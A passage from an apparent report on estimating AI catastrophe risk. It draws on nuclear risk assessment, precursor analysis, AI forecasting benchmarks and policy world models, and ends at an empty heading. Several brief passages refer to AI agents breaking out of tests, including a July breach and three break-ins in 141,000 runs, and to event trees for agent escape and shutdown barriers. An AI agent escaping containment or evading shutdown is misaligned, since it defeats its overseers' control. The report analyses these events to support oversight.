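Taking logarithms turns the equation into n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small *p*, *p* is roughly 3/n when *n* is large.

| Quiet years | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a reasonable place to start counting, and about four years have passed since then without an AI crisis. This rules out only annual risks above about 53%, so the record is consistent with a crisis every other year or one every million years.

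Counting company-years instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound on the industry's risk. Five leading developers over four years make 20 company-years without a crisis, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 14% per company per year. But with five companies at 14% each, the annual upper bound for the whole industry is again 53%.

The bound is also too low if the risk has been growing. If the risk doubled every year as models improved, four years without an event would rule out only a fourth-year risk above 87%, and would set no limit on the fifth year's risk.

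### How the starting assumption decides the answer

An upper bound is not an estimate. To get an estimate, a forecaster can start from a *prior*, a spread of belief over the possible values of the risk before seeing the record, and then update it. A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works as if the forecaster had already watched a + b years and counted *a* crises. After *n* further years with *k* crises, the estimated risk for the next year is

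(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every annual risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice for people who want to assume little, but it puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Beta(1, 99) is for someone who already thinks the risk is around 1%.

| Prior | Estimate before any data | After four quiet years | After ten quiet years | After four quiet years and a crisis in the fifth |
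|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 17% | 8% | 29% |
| Jeffreys' | 50% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.96% | 0.91% | 1.9% |

After four years without a crisis, the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest, entirely because of the choice of prior. The uniform and Jeffreys' priors are less neutral than they sound, since both start from an average risk of 50% a year. Few people believe AI crises are that likely, yet that assumption accounts for most of the 17% estimate. The 0.96% estimate is easier to defend, but only if there was a good reason to start from 1%.

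Waiting won't soon show whether the annual risk of an AI crisis is 1% or 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a crisis is 90.4% if the annual risk is 1%, and 95.1% if it is 0.5%. Ten such years would therefore shift the odds toward the lower figure by only about 5%, and someone who began at 50:50 would end up 51% confident in it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take almost 600 years without a crisis.

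This makes it hard to judge a measure by its results. If a law halves an annual risk of 1%, a decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely without the law as with it.

### Records written by survivors

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Suppose a thousand planets have an extinction risk of 20% a year and another thousand have a risk of 1%. After four years, people are still alive on about 410 of the dangerous planets and 960 of the safe ones, and none of their history books record an extinction. Readers therefore can't learn from the books which kind of planet they live on, and a bound such as 3/n would make them overconfident. One reply is that being alive is itself evidence of low risk, because most planets that still have people are safe ones.

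That dispute matters only for extinction or something close to it. A crisis that killed 50 people, or even 50 million, would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to report it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence, and the formulas above apply.

### Choosing the reference class

Because AI's record is so short, a forecaster may estimate the baseline risk from an older reference class. A frontier model is software, a new technology and a product of a hazardous industry, and each of these classes gives a different estimate.

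Industrial accidents have the longest records. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the risk from nuclear reactors with that of other disasters in the United States. It includes frequencies for accidents with at least 100 deaths, which is near the 50-casualty threshold in the American AI laws. The NRC took some of these frequencies from historical records and calculated others because no such event had occurred.

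Nuclear power is an obvious comparison for a new technology. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five reactors with damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. That is one damaged core per 3,000 reactor-years, or about 0.13 a year with 400 reactors in operation.

| Reference class | Events per year |
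|---|---|
| AI crises since late 2022 | 0 in four years |
| US air crashes with 100 or more deaths | 0.5 |
| Core-damage accidents in 400 reactors | 0.13 |
| US explosions with 100 or more deaths | 0.06 |
| US toxic gas accidents with 100 or more deaths | 0.01 |
| US toxic gas accidents with 1,000 or more deaths | 0.001 |

These frequencies differ by a factor of 500, and a forecaster could defend using any of them for AI. A forecaster who chooses nuclear power must still decide which accidents and reactors to count. One tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima, and Wheatley and colleagues note that people dispute whether to count these as three accidents and whether to include Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima once and leaving out Chernobyl would reduce five accidents to two. Many early accidents happened at experimental research reactors, so the frequency also depends on the years and kinds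 of reactor included, as Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* explains.

A class's average risk can also be wrong for individual members. Wortman, in a preprint on core-damage frequency, distinguishes a reactor fleet's past record from a prediction for one reactor, which can suffer at most one such accident. Likewise, the average risk across all AI developers is a poor guide to the risk from the most careless of them.

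A broad reference class has plenty of events, but they are of the wrong kind, and narrowing it to cases that resemble the new one leaves few or no events. There is no formula for choosing how narrow to go, but a forecaster can choose classes in which harm comes about in a similar way, use more than one, and report the range of estimates. Air crashes are a poor match for AI crises by that standard, because a crash harms mainly the people on board and because airlines had decades to learn from earlier crashes.

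### How engineers estimated meltdowns that had not happened

American nuclear officials had this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know the probability of a meltdown, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, for commercial reactors that had never had one. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how widely the estimates varied. In 1957 officials relied on a poll of experts for a figure of around one in a million per reactor-year. For a 1965 update, one estimate put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation. Another, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion. The manufacturer General Electric put the chance that a reactor wouldn't shut down when it should below one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put the chance of the same failure between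 one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Officials also adopted an informal goal of one in ten million per reactor-year for any single type of accident. Wellock points out that nobody could verify it. By the 3/n rule, verifying it would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years with a thousand reactors.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, broke the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to have their own records. About 60 people worked on it for three years, using two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with a safety system's failure and works backward to the pump faults, valve faults or human errors that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962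 for the US missile programme. The whole approach is called probabilistic risk assessment.

An invented example shows how the two fit together. A pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails if both of its pumps fail, each with a chance of 1 in 100, or if their shared power supply fails, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance that cooling fails is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

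and the fuel melts about once in 900,000 years. The shared power supply accounts for ten elevenths of that risk. Adding a third pump would cut the risk by only 9%, while an engineer who forgot about the power supply would estimate one meltdown in ten million years.

In the NRC study, Rasmussen's team estimated the risk at about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. The plants had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by itself ruled out only risks above 1.5% a year per reactor, 300 times the estimate. The evidence for the lower figure came entirely from the team's event and fault trees, so it depended on whether the team had thought of the important ways a meltdown could happen. The team acknowledged that there was no way to prove it had, but thought a serious omission unlikely.

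### Learning from near misses

The study was poorly received, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an account by the NRC's historian. Outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and criticised the executive summary for hiding the uncertainty. The commission disowned the summary in 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk.

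The Lewis review had also recommended analysing *precursors*, events that could have led to a meltdown if something else had gone wrong as well. The regulator started a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives its history. Analysts went through about 19,400 reports that plants had filed on events between 1969 and 1979, and picked out 169 precursors. They placed each on an event tree and estimated the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core, given the safeguards still in place. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives an accident rate:

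accident rate ≈ (sum of the conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years)

For example, an analyst can estimate the rate of reactor meltdowns from eleven near misses and no accidents. If ten of the near misses each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown and one had a 1-in-10 chance, the expected number of meltdowns is 0.11. Over 500 reactor-years, that is a rate of about one meltdown per 4,500 reactor-years.

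The method uses more of the record, but the result can still depend on very few events. In the example, one event contributes 91% of the risk. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. A mistake about either of these would affect the total more than missing dozens of the others.

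### How the estimates compared with experience

| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Belief among officials before the study | 1 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | 50 |
| US precursors, 1969–1979 | 2,300 |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 160 |
| Accidents worldwide, 15,000 reactor-years | 330 |

The 1975 figure was much closer to the worldwide record than the old belief was, but it was still too low by a factor of nearly seven. Bad luck is a possible but weak explanation. At the 1975 rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average. The chance of at least five accidents would be about 0.1%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of at least that many would be about 4%. However, Rasmussen's team studied two American types of reactor and made no claims about Soviet ones.

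For the American plants of the 1970s, the precursor estimate was 46 times the 1975 figure. That comparison may overstate the gap, because the precursor analysts gave the Three Mile Island meltdown a probability of 1. Wheatley and colleagues argue that this is too high, since the same circumstances might not lead to a meltdown every time. At Three Mile Island, for example, a stuck valve might have closed. Their own analysis suggests that the American rate fell by a factor of about a hundred after the accident, and that recent rates below 100 per million reactor-years, and perhaps as low as 10, are plausible.

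The study did better on causes than on the total. Officials had expected the danger to come from a dramatic rupture, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and faults that disable several systems at once mattered most. The team still missed some causes. A later NRC study lists failing pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems among the things that were less well understood in 1975, along with new ways of stopping an accident in progress. Even between 2000 and 2010, the regulator's models missed 30% of the significant precursors in American plants, according to figures that Wheatley and colleagues cite. They conclude that such models are better for comparing designs than for stating absolute risks. Similarly, the forecaster probably has more reason to trust the audit chain's finding that detection matters most than its 15% estimate.

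Some of the fall from 2,300 to 160 in the precursor estimates was likely whatever the regulator did, because the earlier period ends with Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the American nuclear industry's history. That accident led the regulator to order many changes to plants, which also seem to have contributed to the fall. Sattison attributes it to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures, and the analysts used the same selection criteria for both periods.

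### What a precursor analysis of AI would need

AI has now had near misses, including the July breach at Hugging Face. Estimating the baseline risk from them would require three things that nuclear regulators had and AI regulators mostly lack.

The simplest requirement for estimating a baseline risk is a measure of exposure. For nuclear power, this can be the number of reactors that ran in a given year, which is well known. For AI, the equivalent might be hours of work by agents with internet access, counted separately for each level of capability. Companies rarely publish such counts, though Anthropic's figure of three break-ins in 141,000 test runs is an exception. Without a measure of exposure, a doubling of incidents could mean that agents had become twice as dangerous or that companies were using them twice as much.

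Reporting would also have to become consistent. American nuclear plants must report every failure of a safety function in a standard format, and the regulator keeps inspectors at each plant, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". According to Hunter, plants filed 165 reports in 2024, from which analysts identified nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported, so even this system needed inspectors as well as reports. Sattison still warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the analysts changed their criteria and models too often over the years.

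AI incident data are much worse. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' risk-modelling workshop raised concerns about developers who publicise their successes but not their failures, and about reports with too little detail to show what the AI contributed. They also expected attacks without AI to become hard to find as hackers everywhere adopt it, which would leave researchers with nothing to compare AI-assisted attacks against.

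The hardest requirement is a model of the remaining barriers. When a pump fails, a nuclear analyst knows which other systems could still cool the core and how often each has failed in tests or in real use. Nobody has such a list for an escaped AI agent. If one analyst thinks that one in a thousand breakouts like July's would end in catastrophe, and another thinks one in twenty would, a single such event in a year adds 0.1 percentage points to the first analyst's estimate of annual risk and five to the second's. This disagreement is hardly better than the one over priors, but it is about things people can test, such as how quickly a company notices a staged breakout and whether it can then shut the agents down. The tests would have to cover several barriers together, because their failures are probably linked.

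This work can start before there is a detailed risk model. According to Sattison, the nuclear programme began with crude event trees that ignored most differences between plants and covered only four kinds of initial failure, but they were good enough to estimate the risk for the industry as a whole. An AI regulator could likewise begin with trees for an agent's escape from a test, the theft of a model and a few other starting points. An incident that fitted none of these trees would show where they were incomplete, even if every probability in them was still a guess.

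## Models trained on past events

A forecaster can use a computer model that has learned from thousands of past events, most of them unrelated to AI, instead of building an estimate by hand as the nuclear analysts did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best people. Researchers have also built *policy world models*, which take a policy as input and predict what follows. How much either kind of model can help with a new AI law depends on what the law has in common with the cases the model learned from.

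### How a language model becomes a forecaster

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next word. In the process, the model learns a lot that is useful for forecasting, such as how often governments fall and how long bills sit in committee. The text ends at a certain date, the model's *cut-off*, so the model has no information about later events.

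A developer can then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a narrower task. Here the task is to forecast questions with known answers, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates in a given month. The model produces a probability, the developer scores it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces more forecasts like the ones that scored well. Developers can draw plenty of these questions from elections, prices and court cases, but none from AI catastrophes.

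The model also needs news from after its cut-off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes how a system from the company Cassi AI finds this news. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves articles and filters out irrelevant or old ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The choice of search tool may matter less than expected. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers the forecasting website's tournament for automated forecasters, or bots. Eleven of the bots used the same language model with different search tools, and their scores were too close to tell apart.

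Averaging several forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. If the forecasts are q₁ to qₙ, their mean is *m*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, then

average of (qᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (qᵢ − m)²

The left side is the average Brier score of the separate forecasts, and (m − y)² is the Brier score of their mean. The mean therefore scores better than the separate forecasts do on average, by an amount that depends on how spread out they are. If three samples give 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their scores average 0.117, while their mean of 70% scores 0.09.

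Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, and weak forecasts can make the average less accurate than the strong ones alone. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which the combined forecast of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points per question of a team of professional forecasters, while the combined forecast of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the team.

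### How good the forecasts are

The usual standard for judging AI forecasting systems is the *superforecaster*, a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, and the others included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

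Many ForecastBench questions come from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on these. The rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi AI's system overtook the median superforecaster on these questions.

The human data in this comparison are out of date, because the Forecasting Research Institute last polled superforecasters in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that its first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so it adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they usually do better in teams. Good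 Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

Good Judgment also points out that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Copying a price is a good way to score well, but it doesn't help with a question that no market covers. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the prices it was given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. This included the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than models. It also leaves open how well any of them would do without a price to start from.

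Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline by having its professional forecasters compete against the bots each time. In the following table, a score of zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

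The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although Wilson notes that four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

These results are impressive, but they cover a narrow range of questions. According to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament would resolve between January and May 2026, so everyone could see the answers within a few months. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of catastrophic risk under the Illinois audit rule that soon, or ever observe the same two years without the rule.

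### From ordinary questions to policy questions

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

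Even a perfect conditional forecast has the flaw in the licensing example, where the law looks harmful because governments pass it when they are frightened. The staff suggested asking an AI system for forecasts with and without the measure in every combination of relevant circumstances, then combining the answers. This is the earlier formula for P(Y|do(X)), with a longer list for *z*. Ten yes/no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for a computer. The result would still be wrong if the list left out an important circumstance. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can replay the same situation.

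Forecasting systems also do poorly on questions about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten observes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics) that year. Advances in AI tend to come together, so these misses may be one unlucky forecast counted many times. Or it may be a mistake to start from past frequencies in a field that is speeding up, in which case the same systems would probably underestimate the baseline risk from AI too. Telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help, because, according to the institute's staff, the system just raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what the assumption implies.

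### A policy world model for opioids

A policy world model learns from past policies and outcomes. Users can then change the policy and see how the predicted outcome changes. *Policy4OOD* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for opioid overdoses, which killed about 80,000 Americans in 2023.

The dataset covers 48 states in every month from January 2019 to December 2024, or 3,456 state-months. It contains 12 measures for each state-month, including overdose deaths, unemployment, population by age and race, and drug offences. The model also uses a map of which states share a border, because drugs and patients cross state lines.

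*Policy representation.* A language model breaks state laws on prescription monitoring and recovery services into short statements, such as "prescription monitoring program restricts opioid prescriptions". These statements form a network that connects laws mentioning the same thing. The system converts each item in the network into a list of numbers, then matches it to the nearest entry in a shared vocabulary of typical interventions. Laws that work in similar ways in Kentucky and Tennessee should therefore have similar representations in the model, even if their wording differs.

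A neural network takes six months of this information and predicts deaths over the next six months. The researchers trained it on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was 5% lower than that of the best of nine other methods.

Most of that accuracy did not come from the laws. Ma and colleagues found that removing all the policy information raised the average error by only about 8%. Replacing the network of statements with a hand-made checklist of policy features, such as whether doctors had to consult a monitoring database, raised it by 44%. The checklist therefore produced worse forecasts than leaving out the policies altogether, and representing AI laws with columns like "audits: yes" could cause the same problem.

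The researchers also trained the model on 40 states and tested it on nine others. That makes 49 states, but the dataset has only 48, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The model's average error was 7% lower than the best competing model's, but the results varied so much between the three training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

*Counterfactual query.* To ask what would have happened under another policy, the user changes the policy in the historical record, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. The estimated effect is

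Δ = predicted deaths with the changed policy − predicted deaths with the actual policy

Ma and colleagues tried this on a Tennessee law of April 2021 that tightened oversight of drug treatment providers and recovery homes.

| Change to the record | Predicted effect on deaths, July to December 2021 |
|---|---|
| Remove the law | 62 more |
| Replace it with a Kentucky law on recovery housing | 46 fewer |
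| Introduce it six months earlier | A large increase |

Removing the law raises deaths, which suggests that the law helps, but introducing it earlier also raises them. Ma and colleagues suggest that introducing it too aggressively could have caused "systematic substitution", with people moving from one source of risk to another. The network may also respond erratically to a history unlike any it has seen. The match between the predicted and actual trend in Tennessee doesn't show which explanation is right, because 2021 falls within the period the model was trained on. The paper's text dates the law to April 2021, but its list of policies dates it to 2022, in which case there was no law to remove.

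The researchers also use the model to search for the combination of laws with the fewest predicted deaths. Choosing one of six laws, or none, at each of six dates gives 117,649 possible sequences. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, which devotes most of its trial runs to branches that have done well so far. For Tennessee, the search selected the law that the state had actually passed. For Virginia, it selected a Pennsylvania budget act and a West Virginia act reorganising that state's drug policy office, rather than two laws that expanded services.

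Agreement with Tennessee's legislators is weak evidence of success, since they may not have picked the best law. A search for the best law also tends to select laws whose benefits the model overestimates. If ten laws are equally good and the model's error for each has a standard deviation of 20 deaths, the law that looks best will appear, on average, to save 31 more lives than it does.

Ma and colleagues checked the model's forecasts against what happened, but they couldn't check its counterfactuals, because nobody can observe Tennessee without its law. They acknowledge this and warn that the model doesn't control for everything that might affect both laws and deaths. In their view, the credibility of the counterfactuals depends on how accurate the ordinary forecasts are.

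Accurate forecasts are not enough for that. Suppose deaths depend on how dangerous a state is, D, and how strict its law is, X:

deaths = aD + bX

In a model where deaths equal *aD* + *bX*, *D* is the danger and *X* is the strictness of a state's law. If every state makes its law exactly as strict as the danger requires, *X* always equals *D*, and past data show only the total, (*a* + *b*)*D*. A model with *a* = 10 and *b* = −4 and a model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 both predict 6*D* deaths, so their forecasts are equally accurate, but the law reduces deaths in the first model and increases them in the second. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about epidemics, where a model can predict next week's cases well with the wrong assumptions about how the disease spreads. Real states don't match their laws to the danger this exactly, and a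 researcher can learn about *b* from states that faced the same danger with different laws. But the forecasting error doesn't show whether the model has learned *b* correctly.

### What the same model would have to work with in AI

Opioid researchers have monthly data on deaths in every state. An equivalent dataset for AI would record zero catastrophes throughout. A network trained on it would be most accurate if it predicted zero under every policy, which would imply that no law has any effect.

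The policy columns would be almost as empty, with only three recent state laws that govern largely the same companies. More months of data would help only slowly, because the model needs variation in policy and a law that stays the same for a year adds very little.

Modellers could use smaller incidents as outcome data, but reporting laws distort the counts, and self-reports can be far from the truth. Memon and colleagues mention a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% were breaking the rule. If AI developers' reports about their own compliance were even half as unreliable, a model trained on them would produce badly wrong estimates of the rules' effects.

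### Language models as judges of past policies

A language model is trained on text about thousands of policies outside AI, so it may have learned something general about how people respond to rules. Yanjie He (2026) tested this in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, using 40 policies from 11 countries whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured. Four language models answered questions about each policy under five prompt styles, with ten repetitions, for a total of 8,000 trials. Some questions required a yes or no. For harder ones, the model had to say whether the policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference.

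The study also classified each finding by whether an informed layperson would expect it. Such a person would expect expanding public health insurance to increase the use of healthcare, but would not expect fining parents who collect their children late from daycare to increase lateness.

| Type of question | Cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14 | 98.7% |
| Direction, intuitive finding | 13 | 68.2% |
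| Direction, ambiguous finding | 5 | 72.9% |
| Direction, counterintuitive finding | 8 | 69.0% |

Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but the easy yes/no questions raised that figure. On the directional questions, the models did no worse on counterintuitive findings than on intuitive ones. A difference appeared only when the prompt told them to reason step by step, which raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the intuitive findings and by 14 on the counterintuitive ones. The distinction between the two groups is also imprecise, since the three people who checked the classification agreed only fairly well.

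The models got the daycare case right only 39% of the time, although it is one of the best-known results in behavioural economics. Taking a majority vote of ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive directional questions only from 69% to 72%, because a model that was wrong tended to be wrong in the same way each time. The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on all the directional questions fell from 72% to 34%, about what random guessing would achieve. An official who reveals their own view of a bill in the prompt may therefore get a forecast that repeats it.

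Some of this may be improving, since GPT-5.2 answered 94% of the directional questions correctly and the older GPT-4.1 answered 52%. But the study deliberately used prominent research that the models had probably read, so it tested whether they could recall or reconstruct a published finding. That is easier than predicting the effect of a policy that nobody has studied. Accuracy had no relation to how many citations a finding had. The study takes this as evidence against simple recall, although 40 famous cases is a small sample for detecting such a relation.

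The questions also concerned only the direction of an effect. For the Illinois audits, the estimated reduction in risk ranged from 1% to 57%, and "decrease" would be correct anywhere in that range.

### When no past case is close enough

A model that works well in normal times can fail after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases it learned from and the cases it is applied to. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy whose forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output and consumption. The simulation did much worse on abrupt turning points such as the 2020 pandemic, and a first AI crisis would be at least as abrupt.

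The best remedy is to build in what is already known about how the system works, so that the model has less to learn from data. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for COVID-19 in France. Standard equations calculate how the disease spreads for a given pattern of contact, and a language model is used only to estimate how people react. It receives diaries of pre-pandemic contacts, the current rules and the state of the epidemic, and estimates which contacts would still take place. The equations then produce new infection figures, which go back to the language model for the following week.

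The approach worked fairly well. In the first lockdown, its estimate of daily contacts fell from 12.7 to between 3.2 and 3.7, depending on which of three language models the researchers used. An estimate based on people's actual movements was 3.4. In 13 forecasts of hospital admissions made in autumn 2020, the approach's average error was about half what the same equations produced when contacts were held at their latest level.

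The largest errors came when France imposed its second lockdown after a forecast was made. When rules tightened in this way, projected contacts were 50% too high after four weeks. Given the policies France actually adopted, the system reproduced the course of the epidemic. The structure therefore helps forecast the effects of a policy the user can describe, but it doesn't predict which policy a frightened government will choose.

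The audit chain is a similar structure, and a language model could help with some of its links. "How many developers will publish their audit summaries on time?" is close to an ordinary forecasting tournament question. But infection equations are based on more than a century of observed epidemics, and nobody has equations for how an undetected flaw in a model leads to mass harm, so a structural assumption about that part of the chain is only another guess.

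Modellers can also measure how quickly a model's accuracy falls as cases become less like its training data. Ma and colleagues held back whole states from training. Holding back a whole type of law, or the years after a major change in the drug supply, would be a harder test and closer to the situation in AI. If the error tripled, a forecast for an AI law would need a margin of error at least three times as wide.

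### Tests that give away the answer

A developer can test a forecasting system quickly by asking it about events that have already happened, but the system may have access to the answer. This is called *leakage*. The model's training data may include accounts of the event, or a search may return an article written afterwards.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that leakage may have affected earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters. Possible causes included confusion about models' cut-off dates and errors in the dates Google assigns to articles. In one of the analyses, an AI system achieved a Brier score of 0.108 on already resolved questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results.

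The share of leaked results is small, but so is the system's lead over the superforecasters. If the system was no better than they were, perfect answers to 2.7% of the questions would explain the lead. A system that reads ten search results per question would find at least one leaked result on about 15% of questions, if the leaks were scattered at random. Many of those results might not reveal the answer, but they would need to do so on only about one in six of those questions to explain the lead.

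Leakage can also come from the data. Health agencies revise their figures for weeks after first publishing them, as Memon and colleagues show for flu-like illness in Latin America. A test that uses the final figures gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time. Mao and colleagues kept later hospital figures out of their forecasts, but the language models they used date from long after 2020 and were probably trained on text about the French lockdowns. The large errors around the second lockdown suggest that the models weren't simply reproducing that text.

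ForecastBench and Metaculus rule out this kind of leakage by asking only about the future, but a forecast about audits in 2028 and 2029 can't be scored before 2030. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting startups get faster results by rerunning their systems on stored snapshots of old information. This prevents leaks through search but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

Researchers can test long-range forecasting by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Astral Codex Ten calls an AI with no knowledge of modern events the dream set-up for such tests. For example, a model trained on text up to 1974 could estimate the rate of reactor meltdowns, and researchers could compare its estimate with the actual rate in the following decades and with the *Reactor Safety Study*. But much less text exists from before 1974, so the model would probably be weaker than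 current models, and a poor result would not prove much about them. A good result would show that the model could forecast what happened under the rules regulators adopted, but not that it could forecast what would have happened under other rules.

### When people adapt to the rule

A model with plenty of data, no leakage and an excellent record can still fail because the policy changes how people behave. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, in 1976. As Mi and colleagues restate it, people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. For example, Ma and colleagues cite evidence that limits on opioid prescribing reduced the harm from prescription drugs but increased exposure to illegal opioids, which carry a higher risk of overdose.

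The same thing could easily happen with AI incidents. Suppose developers have 200 near misses a year and voluntarily report half of them. An analyst with good data learns that the true number is twice the reported number. A new law then subjects developers who report near misses to publicity and investigations, and they start reporting only a quarter. Reports fall from 100 to 50. Still doubling the reports, the analyst estimates that near misses have fallen from 200 to 100 and credits the law with halving them, although there are still 200 a year.

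Economists responded to Lucas with structural models, which derive behaviour from people's goals and constraints instead of projecting past behaviour forward. In the simplest version for this example, a company reports a near miss if

r < qF

where *r* is the cost of reporting, *q* is the chance that the regulator discovers a concealed incident, and *F* is the penalty for concealment. Take the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation as the penalty. If reporting costs $100,000, a company reports whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the law raises the cost to $300,000, the threshold rises to 30%, and a company that puts the chance at 20% switches from reporting to hiding. The model predicts the change before anyone has data from the new regime.

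Such a model's predictions depend on its assumptions about what people want. The leaders at OpenAI who missed the early signs of the July breach, for example, weren't weighing penalties against costs. Learning the behaviour from data instead is open to Lucas's objection again. Mi and colleagues, for example, use economic theory for the economy as a whole but copy their households' behaviour from survey data, which reflect the policies in force at the time. They report that a language model using their simulator to choose taxes raised simulated GDP by 10% compared with one that chose without it, but real households might have reacted differently.

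The critique is weaker when a policy changes little. Moving a reporting deadline from 15 days to 10 will probably not alter a company's overall approach to disclosure, so past behaviour is a reasonable guide. Compulsory audits or a licensing requirement for training models would change incentives much more, but a regulator could at least measure some of the quantities in the structural model directly. Inspectors at nuclear plants already catch some unreported events, and a few years of surprise inspections at AI developers would give a first estimate of *q*.

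## Counterfactual reasoning and its tests in simulated worlds

Most lessons people draw from an accident contain a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. "An outside monitor would have prevented the July breach" is an example. Someone who believes it will expect monitors to prevent future breaches too, so a mistake about the past can easily lead to a mistaken forecast.

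### Building a counterfactual

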